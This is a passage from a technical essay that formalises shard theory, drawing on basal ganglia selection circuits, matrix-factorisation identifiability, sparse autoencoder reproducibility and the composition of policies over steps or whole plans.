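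The saliences in the table come from a simulation of the full circuit that Gurney and colleagues ran in 1998. A channel with salience 0.6 became active first and won. A second channel with salience 0.5 then lost, and a third with salience 0.8 took over. When they repeated the run without the link from the pallidum to the subthalamic nucleus, the winners' outputs no longer fell far enough, and the second channel made the first channel's output rise.

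Dopamine changes how easily a channel wins. In the simplified circuit, its effect on D1 cells amounts to a larger or smaller weight on s_i. With saliences of 0.6 and 0.5:

| Weight on own salience | Output of channel 1 | Output of channel 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.57 | Neither wins |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.27 | Channel 1 wins |
| 3.6 | 0 | 0 | Both win |

Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, varied simulated dopamine in a small robot that followed walls, looked for cylinders and carried them to a lit corner. They used an extended version of the circuit that includes feedback through the thalamus. With too little dopamine, the robot slowed down or could not start moving, and stronger saliences partly restored its behaviour. With too much, losing actions still affected the robot's movements,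 and it sometimes switched behaviour more often. At either extreme, it could also get stuck in a behavioural trap. These effects resemble some seen in animals and people with disturbed dopamine, though the experiment shows only that the circuit could produce them.

Prescott and colleagues turn each output y_i into a gating signal, e_i = 1 − y_i/y_C, cut off at 0 and 1, where y_C is the resting output. This is a gate in the sense used for shards, but its value depends on every channel's salience. In the first table, channel 1's gate goes from 1 to 0 when channel 3 arrives, even though channel 1's salience stays at 0.6. The additive model would need an extra term for each pair of shards to express this effect, whereas in the basal ganglia model it follows from the shared excitation.

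The circuit simplifies the biology. Humphries and Gurney, who helped create the model, point out that the globus pallidus contains at least two populations of cells with different inputs and targets, while the model has only one. The model also selects actions without any of the striatum's internal wiring, so it does not explain what that wiring does.

### Channel outputs as log-probabilities

The piecewise-linear circuit selects a channel, but it isn't obvious what its outputs measure. In *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, Bogacz and Gurney (2007) gave the outputs an exact meaning by starting from the best rule for deciding from noisy evidence and working out how the same circuit could implement it.

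Their standard case is an animal that watches a noisy field of moving dots and reports the direction of motion with an eye movement. Sensory neurons tuned to each direction fire irregularly, and neurons in the cortex add up the firing over time. Let Y_i be the total for option i. Assume that the samples for the correct option have mean μ₊, those for every other option have mean μ₋, and all have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The log-likelihood that option i is the correct one is then y_i plus a constant that is the same for every option, where

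y_i = Y_i · (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ²

If all options are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that option i is correct:

P_i = exp(y_i) / Σ_k exp(y_k)

This is a softmax with the accumulated evidence as logits. The decision rule is to collect evidence until some P_i passes a threshold, then act. For two options, no rule with the same error rate is faster on average, and for more than two, this holds in the limit as the error rate approaches zero.

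The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and a neuron cannot have a negative firing rate, so Bogacz and Gurney let each output channel represent the negative logarithm:

OUT_i = −ln P_i = −y_i + ln Σ_k exp(y_k)

The output for option i falls as that option becomes more probable, and the action starts when the output drops below a threshold, as disinhibition requires. The D1 cells supply the term −y_i. The term ln Σ_k exp(y_k) is the same for every channel, which fits the diffuse excitation from the subthalamic nucleus.

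The derivation uses two assumptions about neurons. Subthalamic cells respond exponentially to their input, so STN_i = exp(y_i − GP). The pallidum responds to the subthalamic total T with GP = T − ln T. Adding up the subthalamic channels gives

T = exp(ln T − T) · Σ_k exp(y_k) = T · exp(−T) · Σ_k exp(y_k)

Dividing both sides by T and rearranging gives exp(T) = Σ_k exp(y_k), so T = ln Σ_k exp(y_k), which is the required term.

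For example, if two options have evidence of 2 and 1, the log-sum-exponential is 2.31 and the outputs are 0.31 and 1.31. These are the negative logarithms of the softmax probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27. If the agent acts only when a probability exceeds 0.95, an output must fall below 0.051, which requires one option's evidence to lead the other's by more than 2.94. With ten options, nine of them level, the leader needs an advantage of more than 5.14.

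The exponential response of subthalamic neurons was a risky prediction, since earlier models of the circuit assumed a linear or S-shaped one. Bogacz and Gurney found that exponential curves fitted published recordings well, but the recordings covered only seven neurons, driven by injected current rather than natural input. The pallidum's response only has to roughly match the form the model specifies. In simulations with ten options and a 1% error rate, a version with an exactly linear pallidum took 607 milliseconds to decide, compared with 628 for a model whose evidence accumulators inhibit one another and 676 for a simple race to a fixed total.

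When Bogacz and Gurney put the remaining pathways back, the outputs were still exactly the negative log-probabilities, −ln P_i, if the connection strengths satisfied two equations. One of the equations requires a fixed balance between the D1 and D2 pathways. Dopamine shifts that balance, so with fixed connections the outputs equal −ln P_i at only one dopamine level. Above that level, every output is lower than −ln P_i and the agent acts on weaker evidence. Bogacz and Gurney did not analyse dopamine, but they suggested that it might set the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

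The result connects channels to the additive model if each channel is an action and the shards supply the evidence. If y for each action is the additive model's logit, the difference between two channels' outputs is the negative log-odds of the two actions. But a channel could instead represent a shard, as it does when the competitors are whole systems such as feeding and escape. The softmax then runs over shards, as in Chan's toy example, and P_i corresponds to shard i's weight in a mixture. The circuit does the same arithmetic in both cases, so resemblance to the basal ganglia does not by itself favour either model.

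Response times could help to distinguish these models. Suppose there are two options, each active shard adds a constant amount per second to the evidence for one over the other, and the agent acts when the difference reaches z or −z. If the total rate is A and the noise has size c, the standard result is log-odds of 2Az/c² and a mean decision time of (z/A) · tanh(Az/c²). The log-odds are proportional to the rate, so the shards' effects on them still add. Two agreeing shards that each produce log-odds of 4 alone produce 8 together, and the decision takes about half as long. If they disagree, the log-odds are 0 and the decision takes about twice as long as with one shard. If the agent instead draws one shard and uses only its evidence, the decision takes as long with both shards active as with one. A softmax over fixed logits does not predict decision times.

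Bogacz and Gurney show that if cortical evidence accumulators inhibit one another so that each receives the same total inhibition, every y_i falls by the same amount and the outputs do not change. Inhibition between accumulators can therefore alter the agent's choices only if it affects some options more than others.

### Go and no-go weights

So far, the D2 cells have only helped to regulate the circuit. Another line of models gives them a learned role, in which D1 cells store reasons to take an action and D2 cells store reasons not to. In 2014, the psychologists Anne Collins and Michael Frank put this into a compact form that they called opponent actor learning. Each action a has a "go" weight G(a) and a "no-go" weight N(a), both positive. After the action, the agent computes a prediction error δ, the reward it received minus the reward it expected, and updates both weights with a learning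 rate α:

G(a) ← G(a) + α δ G(a)

N(a) ← N(a) − α δ N(a)

The action's logit is then

z(a) = β_G G(a) − β_N N(a)

and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Dopamine at the time of choice raises β_G and lowers β_N. A better result than expected strengthens the go weight and weakens the no-go weight, and a disappointment does the reverse. Because each change is proportional to the weight itself, go weights differ most between good options and no-go weights differ most between bad ones.

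Suppose two good options have (G, N) weights of (4, 0.2) and (2, 0.45), and two bad ones have (0.45, 2) and (0.2, 4). With β_G = β_N = 1, the log-odds of choosing the better option are 2.25 in each pair. If dopamine changes β_G to 1.3 and β_N to 0.7, the log-odds become 2.78 for the good pair and 1.73 for the bad pair. If it changes β_G to 0.7 and β_N to 1.3, these log-odds swap. A model with one value per action and a temperature can't raise the log-odds for one pair while lowering them for the other, because changing the temperature scales all differences by the same factor.

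In shard terms, this is an additive model with two influences on every action and gates that depend on dopamine. A no-go weight on stepping into Ghost would also supply the aversion that the gradient-routing agent of Cloud and colleagues lacked. But the softmax still picks an action even if every action has a large no-go weight. Those weights can stop the agent altogether only if the model has a threshold like the one in the channel models or an explicit option to do nothing.

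### Doing nothing and carrying on

A threshold allows outcomes other than selecting exactly one action. Prescott and colleagues distinguish clean selection of one action from no selection, partial selection, distorted selection (one action wins but another leaks through) and multiple selection. In the simplified circuit, saliences of 0.6 and 0.5 at the middle dopamine level give a distorted selection, because channel 2's output of 0.27 is slightly below rest and its gate is 0.11. A softmax or a mixture can imitate no selection if the modeller adds doing nothing as an action with its own logit. In the channel model, inaction happens when no request is strong enough against the competition.

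When two opposed shards are equally strong, a softmax agent chooses at random, whereas a channel agent hesitates. Hesitation seems at least as realistic for a person torn between eating dinner and working. It can also be harmful, because an agent that waits for a clear winner may miss both opportunities. Noisy evidence eventually breaks a tie, but if the saliences are fixed and equal, the tie might persist.

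The feedback loop through the thalamus adds persistence. When a channel wins, its target in the thalamus is released from inhibition and excites the cortical region that made the request, which strengthens the request. If this feedback adds 0.1 to the winner's salience and feeding has a salience of 0.6, the salience of drinking has to exceed 0.7 for drinking to take over. Once it does, the salience of feeding has to exceed that of drinking by more than 0.1 for feeding to regain control. The animal still alternates between food and water, but in longer bouts.

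Feedback of this kind works well against small fluctuations between closely matched requests, but an agent whose gates change sharply needs some other way to commit to a goal. When the earlier agent that alternated between squares X and Y steps from X to Y, the cheese channel has a salience of 0 plus the feedback and the corner channel has a salience of 1, so the agent continues toward the cheese only if the feedback exceeds 1. Feedback that strong would also keep an animal eating when the salience of escape was higher than that of feeding by as much as 1.

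### Where salience comes from

The channel models do not derive the saliences. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that evolution and reinforcement learning both shape them, and that the striatum combines a command with information about its context, which can raise or lower the command's salience. Context would then activate a shard through its salience, but the 2001 model takes salience as an input. Bogacz and Gurney likewise cover only well-practised tasks, in which the animal already knows which response goes with which stimulus. Later models add learning in the connections from cortex to striatum.

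Saliences also have to be comparable. The requests to drink and to flee come from different systems, and a selector that chooses the request with the larger salience works only if both saliences are on the same scale. Summing value functions has the same difficulty. Redgrave and colleagues consider the idea that the pattern of firing in a group of neurons represents the command, while the overall intensity represents its importance. Every system's salience would then be in the same units, although systems could still differ in how intensely they fire for equally important things.

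A single number per request cannot represent a system's second choice. Like Humphrys's winner-take-all rules, the circuit therefore misses a compromise such as coffee, unless coffee has its own channel and both systems contribute to it. The models don't explain how the brain divides behaviour into channels. Redgrave and colleagues list this among their open questions, and ask how the units of selection change as a skill becomes automatic.

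The channel models also mostly lack plans. Two of the robot's five behaviours, picking up a cylinder and putting it down, are fixed sequences timed by an internal clock, and the other three respond to what the robot senses at that moment. No channel evaluates where an action will lead, so these models have the same difficulty with distant doughnuts as the additive model. In 1999, Redgrave and colleagues proposed a hierarchy that could support longer pursuits, though they described it only in words. A competition at the top decides the general course of action, such as restoring energy, and the winner primes the systems that can carry it out. Those systems then compete, and a further competition settles the movements. A shard that won at the top could therefore affect many later actions without competing for each one.

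## The objection that any policy can be split into shards

In the models so far, the modeller chooses the shards. A modeller who picks the gates and preferences after watching an agent act might be able to find shards in any behaviour. Several early readers of shard theory suspected this.

Chan agreed that describing agents as collections of policy fragments feels obviously right, and for that reason thought it uninformative. He argued that "you can almost always chunk up an agent's policy into lots of policy fragments", even if the agent is rational and has a single goal. He took the substantive claim to be that different shards care about different things, such as juice or sweets, and that claim didn't match his inner experience.

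Another reader compared the theory with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, in which one part of the network chooses moves and another, V, estimates how good a position is. To this reader, shard theory seemed to replace V with a set of shards. But neural networks often learn context-dependent behaviour anyway, so the reader asked whether shard theory predicts anything that "V is a neural network" does not. The critic who said the theory restates a common assumption about neural networks summed up that assumption as "assume they're just a set of heuristics". Turner replied that he takes the phrase to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory is about how heuristics interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

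That reply concerns how shards develop. It doesn't answer Chan's point, which has an exact form in every model.

### Shards that fit anything

Suppose first that a preference term in the additive model may depend on the situation. One shard then reproduces any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The modeller sets its gate to 1 everywhere, the baseline to 0, and

u(s,a) = ln π(a|s)

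The exponentials of these logits are the policy's probabilities, which already sum to 1, so the softmax returns π. Requiring shards to be active only in some contexts doesn't remove the objection. The modeller can sort situations into weekdays and weekends and give each group a shard with the same preference term and a gate that is 0 outside the group. The agent then has a "weekday shard" and a "weekend shard", even if it always ignores the day.

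Suppose instead that preference terms may depend only on the action. An agent with A actions then needs at most A shards, one per action, with these preferences and gates:

u_i(a) = 1 if a = i, and 0 otherwise

g_i(s) = ln π(i|s) − min_b ln π(b|s)

Subtracting the smallest log-probability makes every gate zero or positive, and it shifts all the logits equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. An agent in a maze might move up, down, left or right, or stay put, with probabilities 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The gates of the five shards, one per move, are then 2.48, 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 20, gives back the original probabilities. The same method works in every square of every maze.

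If gates may also be negative, four preference terms chosen at random can almost always reproduce the policy. Five moves have only four independent log-odds, so the four gates in each square are the solution of four linear equations.

A mixture of A experts, each of which always takes one particular action, can also reproduce any policy, including one that never takes some actions, if the weights are w_i(s) = π(i|s). Requiring shards to pursue long-term goals doesn't solve the problem. A commenter on *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* asked what stops people from explaining arbitrary behaviour by saying that a shard bid for it, and suggested that shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted maximisers. The post's author answered "Basically, yes." But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann,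 2017) uses a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else. No policy can get more than 1 per step, so the agent's own policy, however odd, is optimal for that reward.

Many networks can already be read as a set of shards. If the last layer is linear, the logit for each action is a bias plus the sum of the activations feeding that layer, each multiplied by its weight for that action. Calling the activations gates and the weights preference terms gives an additive model that reproduces the logits exactly but gives no information about the network beyond its architecture.

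### Different shards, same behaviour

Fixing the number of shards at some smaller K still leaves a good deal of choice. Let G be the table of gates, with a row for each situation and a column for each shard, and let U be the table of preferences, with a row for each shard and a column for each action. The shards' contribution to the logits is the matrix product GU. For any invertible K × K matrix M,

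GU = (GM)(M⁻¹U)

so the gates GM and the preferences M⁻¹U produce exactly the same behaviour in every situation in the table.

For example, a cheese shard might add its gate g₁ to the logit of going up, and a corner shard might add its gate g₂ to the logit of going right. Another description of the same agent has an "either goal" shard and a "cheese over corner" shard. The first has gate g₁ + g₂ and adds half of it to both logits. The second has gate g₁ − g₂, adds half of it to the logit of going up, and subtracts half from the logit of going right. For any pair of gates, both descriptions give going up a logit of g₁ and going right a logit of g₂.

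The second description has a negative gate whenever the corner shard is stronger, so requiring non-negative gates would exclude it, but not every alternative. For example, the cheese shard's gate could be g₁ + ½g₂ if the corner shard, still with gate g₂, also subtracted half a unit from the logit of going up. All the gates would then be non-negative, but the corner shard would have an aversion to cheese that no observer could confirm or refute.

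Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the policy, so a shard that favours going up can't be told apart from one that opposes every other move by the same amount. The ambiguity is worse with only two actions. In the earlier doughnut example, the log-odds of 1.3 came from a doughnut shard adding 1.5 and a thinness shard subtracting 0.2. Shards adding 10 and subtracting 8.7 would produce the same choices, and so would a doughnut shard adding 1.3 on its own.

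A mixture can also be split in more than one way, though with less freedom because its weights and policies must remain probabilities. The earlier friendship shard gives dinner a probability of 0.70 and the desk 0.01, and the work shard swaps those probabilities. If neither shard's weight ever rises above 0.75, two milder shards fit equally well. One gives dinner 0.53 and the desk 0.18, the other swaps them, and each takes complete control when the corresponding original shard's weight reaches 0.75.

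### Which restrictions on gates make the shards unique

Statisticians call this problem matrix factorisation, the task of recovering two tables from their product. The factors are "essentially unique" if all solutions differ only in the order and scale of their components. For shards, this means the only possible changes are swapping labels or rescaling, such as doubling a shard's gate while halving its preferences.

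The model is testable when it has few shards. A five-move agent has four independent log-odds per square, which can represent any behaviour, but two shards with fixed preferences confine those log-odds to a plane. A policy whose log-odds fall outside that plane refutes the model. For a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, even a hundred such shards would be a severe restriction. But no limit on K removes the ambiguity due to the matrix M, so some other constraint is needed to select one pair of tables.

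The simplest sufficient condition in this literature is separability. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) defines a non-negative table as separable if every component has a row in which it alone is nonzero. For shards, this means each shard is the only active one in at least one context. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most data sets don't meet this condition for both factors.

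Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved uniqueness under a weaker condition, and their theorem suits shards because preferences may have any sign. It requires that:

- the gates are non-negative and "sufficiently scattered", meaning that contexts vary widely enough in which shards they activate;
- the preference terms are linearly independent;
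- among all the pairs of tables that fit, the modeller takes the one whose preference terms span the smallest volume, after scaling each shard's gates to sum to 1 over the contexts.

The volume rule excludes the corner shard's spurious aversion to cheese. If g₁ and g₂ each sum to 1, the altered gate g₁ + ½g₂ sums to 1.5. Scaling it back to 1 multiplies the cheese shard's preferences by 1.5, and the two preference terms then span an area 1.5 times as large. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true gates are scattered enough, any mixing that keeps them non-negative increases the volume.

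With two shards, "sufficiently scattered" means the same as "separable", and each shard must sometimes act alone. The condition is less demanding with three shards. For example, six contexts could cover every arrangement in which one shard supplies 70% of the total gate, another supplies 30% and the third is silent. These gates are sufficiently scattered even though no shard ever acts alone. Gates split 60% and 40% are not, because the larger share has to exceed two thirds. According to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), a necessary condition is that each face of the region of non-negative values contains some rows, so each shard has to be silent in some contexts, as the verbal theory already predicts.

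But the condition applies to the true gates, which the modeller can't see. In the mixture of friendship and work, the smallest-volume solution is the pair of milder shards. That solution would be wrong if the real shards were the more extreme pair and never had full control.

Sparseness can replace both the sign restriction and the volume rule. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) studies tables in which every context leaves at least one component at zero. When the cheese shard is inactive, the log-odds lie in the subspace spanned by the other shards' preferences. Enough such contexts determine that subspace. Once the modeller knows the corresponding subspace for every shard, the preferences follow from where the subspaces intersect.

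The number of contexts needed to guarantee a unique solution depends on how the contexts are arranged. For three shards, Cohen and Gillis construct nine contexts, three in which each shard is silent, that have exactly two solutions, which contradicts an earlier published theorem. With four shards, even 32 contexts can leave two solutions. Randomly placed contexts would almost never produce these arrangements. If a fixed proportion of gates is silent and the contexts are well spread, the number of contexts that guarantees uniqueness grows only in proportion to the number of shards.

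These theorems assume no more shards than independent log-odds, so in a five-move maze they cover at most four. They therefore don't apply to the five "go up"-style shards, even though those shards' gates are non-negative and at least one is always silent. Other results cover larger sets of shards but require much sparser gates. One that Cohen and Gillis cite from earlier work guarantees that ten shards in the five-move maze are unique, given enough contexts, if no more than two are ever active at once. If three or more can be active together, the shards might still be unique, but the result doesn't guarantee it. For ten shards with two active at a time, a bound in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) implies that 2,700 randomly drawn contexts are enough for 95% confidence. That result assumes exact data. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries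 for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, where the shards can be recovered up to an error that depends on the noise.

Sparse autoencoders are a practical example of this. They split a network's activations into non-negative intensities times fixed directions, which is the product GU with directions in place of preferences. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on the same data from the same model that differed only in their random starting weights. For autoencoders with 131,000 components trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the components were shared across runs.

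*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examines the components that fail to reappear, using 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. A component reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, but most reappeared either almost always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction. As a group, though, they spanned much the same subspace in every run. This looks like the effect of the matrix M, with different runs producing different axes for the same subspace. The results also suggest that the components that matter most to the network are more reproducible, which is more favorable to shards than the 30% figure.

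Knowing the directions may still not settle the intensities. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some sets of directions, two equally accurate encoders can disagree about which components are active. The five one-move shards have a simple version of this problem, since raising all five gates by the same amount doesn't change behaviour. One of the paper's assumptions is that no two components always occur together. If a juice shard and a bottle shard always have equal gates, only the sum of their preferences affects behaviour, so an observer has no grounds for counting them as two shards.

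### Goals and new situations

A modeller can also tie each shard's preferences to a goal instead of choosing them freely. A cheese shard could favour whichever move shortens the path to the cheese, wherever it is, and a corner shard could do the same for the corner. The maze then determines U, and only the gates remain free. In a square where the path to the cheese goes up and the path to the corner goes right, two gates have to account for four log-odds, so the model makes two predictions, for instance that the agent is equally likely to go down, go left or stay put. But if the modeller can keep adding goals, four goals in four different directions can again reproduce any behaviour in that square, at least with signed gates.

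Predicting behaviour in new layouts is a harder test for the one-move shards, because they have no gates for squares the modeller hasn't seen. Turner defends shard theory along these lines, arguing that people obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat because such situations resemble those in which deference earned reinforcement. Under the theory, it would be surprising if normal people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. But any account in which people generalise from similar experiences makes the same prediction, so the example can't distinguish shards from an ordinary neural network. In the comments under the original essay, a reader who asked for falsifiable predictions was told that the theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions, such as that the brain does reinforcement learning, and that it doesn't exclude wide ranges of values or actions.

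A fair test would fit the gates as functions of measurable cues on some mazes, predict the agent's moves on others, and compare the results with those of a flexible network trained to imitate the same agent. Even if the shard model predicted clearly better, that would support only the sum of the shards, not this particular way of splitting it. If the gates are weighted sums of cues, the mixed gates GM are too, so both versions make identical predictions in every new maze.

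### Compression

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* says that a shard model fails if it doesn't "compress our observations well". Its author illustrates this with a maze agent that has a cheese shard and a corner shard, whose contexts might be the distance from the cheese or the time since the start. Counting bits makes the criterion exact. The total cost of a model is the length of its own description plus the cost of encoding the observed moves with its probabilities:

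L = L(model) + Σ_t −log₂ π(a_t|s_t)

Suppose someone records 10,000 moves across 1,000 squares. Encoding them takes 2.32 bits per move, or about 23,200 bits, if the five moves are treated as equally likely. The one-move shards need four nonzero gates per square. At 8 bits per gate, the gates alone take 32,000 bits, so the criterion rules these shards out. If a corner shard alone reduces the encoding to 1.2 bits per move, and adding a cheese shard reduces it to 1.1, the cheese shard saves 1,000 bits. It belongs in the model only if its preferences and gate take fewer than 1,000 bits to describe. With 1,000 moves instead of 10,000, it would save only 100 bits and might not be worth including. The criterion therefore determines how many shards the evidence supports, which none of the other restrictions do.

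This test doesn't determine whether shards are the right components. Any short program that reproduces the agent's behaviour, including one that pursues a single goal, passes the test as one always-active shard with u = ln π. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar result about splitting a policy into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program, and argued that in any reasonable programming language the simplest splits include degenerate ones, such as a planner that ignores the reward. They also showed that any sensible split has a counterpart of about the same length in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner tries to minimise it. The shard version of this reversal multiplies a gate and its preferences by −1, which the rule against negative gates excludes.

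Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer has to add assumptions that behaviour can't supply. Their observer knows the policy perfectly and nothing else. Someone studying an artificial network can also change its internals, and descriptions that imply the same choices for the unmodified network may imply different results after the change. In the maze example, switching off the cheese shard leaves a logit of g₂ for going right and 0 for going up, while switching off the "cheese over corner" shard leaves both moves with ½(g₁ + g₂). If removing some part of the network produces the first pattern in maze after maze, and removing no part produces the second, that is a reason to prefer the cheese shard, and no record of the agent's ordinary moves could have provided it.

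## Combining influences at each step or over whole plans

The same shards could lead to different predicted behaviour, depending on whether their scores apply to single actions or whole plans. Pope and Turner had shards bid for plans because they expected learning to penalise a baby for turning toward the juice, then toward a friendly adult, then back toward the juice. Most of the formal models instead combine influences on the next action and recombine them in each new situation. A language model that adds influences on each next token does the same.

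### A choice that leads to a conflict

Suppose an agent moves twice, first left or right and then up or down. Two shards are active throughout and assign equal probability to left and right. After a move to the left, shard 1 assigns probability 0.9 to up and 0.1 to down, while shard 2 does the reverse. After a move to the right, both shards assign equal probability to up and down.

The step rule multiplies the shards' policies in each situation and renormalises there. For the first move, both products are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the agent goes left half the time and walks into the conflict. The path rule multiplies the probabilities that the shards give to whole paths and renormalises once:

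| Path | Shard 1 | Shard 2 | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.13 |
| Left, down | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.13 |
| Right, up | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.37 |
| Right, down | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.37 |

The products for the paths to the left sum to 0.045 and those for the paths to the right sum to 0.125, so the agent goes right about 74% of the time. Neither shard alone prefers right, but combining them favors right because every path to the left scores poorly under one of them.

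This gives the two rules different interaction contrasts. Each shard alone leaves the log-odds of right over left at 0. Both shards together also leave them at 0 under the step rule, but raise them to 1.02 under the path rule. An experimenter who recorded only first moves would therefore see an interaction in a path-rule agent, even though the shards' influences add exactly in the log-odds between complete paths. For example, the log-odds of "left, up" over "right, up" are 0.59 from shard 1 plus −1.61 from shard 2.

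### The future normaliser

The two rules differ by a single term. Let w(s,a) = Π_i π_i(a|s)^g_i be the weighted product of the shards' policies, with gates that stay constant. Define N(s) as the total product of all paths that start in s:

N(s) = Σ_a w(s,a) · N(s′)

Here s′ is the situation that follows the action, and N is 1 at the end of the episode. The path rule is then

π(a|s) = w(s,a) · N(s′) / N(s)

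The step rule leaves out N(s′), the future normaliser. In the example, N is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 after left and 0.5 after right, so the path rule favours right by ln(0.5/0.18) ≈ 1.02. The term ln N(s′) enters an action's logit as a value would, and an agent can also compute it backwards from the end. However, it measures how well the shards' later choices overlap, not how much reward they bring.

The gates determine whether the path rule avoids conflict. With both gates at 1, N also falls when both shards are indifferent among several options. If there were ten equally good options after right, N there would be 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the agent would be more likely to go left, into the conflict, where N is 0.18. With both gates at one half, N after right is 1 regardless of the number of equally good options, and N after left is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. The agent then goes right with probability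 1/1.6 = 0.625. In general, if the gates sum to 1, N equals 1 when the shards have identical policies from then on and is smaller when they differ.

Chance creates another difficulty. Suppose going left leads with equal probability to full agreement (N = 1) or almost total conflict (N = 0.01), while going right always leads to N = 0.3. Summing the products of the paths gives left an average of 0.505, so the agent prefers left. But this treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose. If the agent averages ln N instead, left is equivalent to a guaranteed N of 0.1, so the agent prefers right.

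### Exact composition when the agent can steer chance

Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, found a class of problems in which separately learned controllers combine without error. Left alone, the system moves at random according to passive dynamics p(s′|s). A controller can replace these with any other probabilities u(s′|s), as long as it doesn't make an impossible move possible. Each step costs q(s) for being in situation s plus KL(u‖p) for changing the dynamics, and the last situation adds a final cost f. If v(s) is the lowest expected total cost from s, its desirability is z(s) = exp(−v(s)). The best controller then satisfies

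exp(q(s)) · z(s) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s) · z(s′)

u*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) · z(s′) / Σ_x p(x|s) · z(x)

The equation for z is linear, whereas the usual equation for optimal values contains a maximum. Solutions of a linear equation add. Take several problems that differ only in their final costs f_k, and a new problem whose final cost satisfies exp(−f) = Σ_k w_k exp(−f_k). Its desirability is Σ_k w_k z_k(s) in every situation, and its best controller is

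u*(s′|s) = Σ_k m_k(s) · u_k*(s′|s), with m_k(s) = w_k z_k(s) / Σ_j w_j z_j(s)

The weights in this mixture follow from the problem. Each component's weight depends on how well it is expected to perform from the current situation, so the weight rises as the agent nears that component's goal. In the earlier corridor, with juice ten steps to the left and a friend ten steps to the right, an agent that redrew a shard at every step with equal weights took a random walk. Suppose instead that the weights are set this way, each step costs 0.43, and each controller assigns infinite cost to ending at the other's goal. The juice controller's weight is 0.5 in the middle, 0.88 one step toward the juice, and 0.98 two steps toward it, so the agent soon commits to one goal.

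Todorov saw the same behaviour in a simulated two-joint arm, whose movements he divided into about 20 million states. He mixed the best controllers for two targets, and the hand went to one or the other depending on where it started, switching if pushed off course. He wrote that the controller would aim between the targets if they were closer together or the final costs were less steep. He called these results preliminary.

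He also looked for the smallest set of components that would still approximate the solution well. In a problem with 200 possible places to leave a disk, 70 or even 40 components gave good approximations except near the edge. These components resembled smooth waves across the whole disk, and some had negative desirability in places, so they were not controllers with goals of their own. The components that describe an agent's behaviour most compactly may therefore not correspond to anything it seeks.

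The key restriction is that noise and controls must act in the same subspace, so the agent can push the system only in directions that noise also pushes it (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012, *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*). This is why adding desirabilities is correct here, although adding N was wrong for the coin toss, which the agent could not influence.

When transitions are deterministic, the path rule belongs to Todorov's class. If Z(s) = Σ_a w(s,a), the passive dynamics are the step rule, and q(s) = −ln Z(s), then his linear equation becomes the equation for N. A path-rule agent therefore acts like a controller that follows the step rule by default and is penalized both for visiting states where the shards' policies overlap poorly and for departing from the default.

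### Averaging soft values

Todorov's composite succeeds if it reaches either goal. An agent that should satisfy two shards together, such as one for stacking blocks and one for avoiding an obstacle, needs a different rule. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, studied this case with soft values, which count the randomness of the policy as well as reward. With temperature τ, the best policy and the value of a situation are

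π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ], with V(s) = τ ln Σ_b exp[Q(s,b)/τ]

Averaging two soft Q-functions and applying a softmax is therefore the same as multiplying their two policies with weights of one half. This is the step rule, and Haarnoja and colleagues derived a limit on how wrong it can be. Let Q̄ be the average of the two optimal Q-functions, and let Q* be the optimal Q-function for the average of the two rewards. At a temperature of 1,

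Q̄(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) ≥ Q̄(s,a) − C(s,a)

C(s,a) = γ E[D(s′) + max_b C(s′,b)], with D(s) = −2 ln Σ_a √(π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s))

D is the Rényi divergence of order one half, which is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when they have no action in common. The average is never too low, because each Q-function is computed as if its own shard will control the later actions. In the two-move example with γ = 1, the average overestimates the value of left by 0.51, and the bound is 1.02.

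A second theorem uses the values of C in the situations the agent visits to bound how much it loses by acting on the average. Haarnoja and colleagues thought the bound was probably quite loose, but it still implies that shards combine best when each allows many actions. If two shards each allow only one action and those actions differ, their divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

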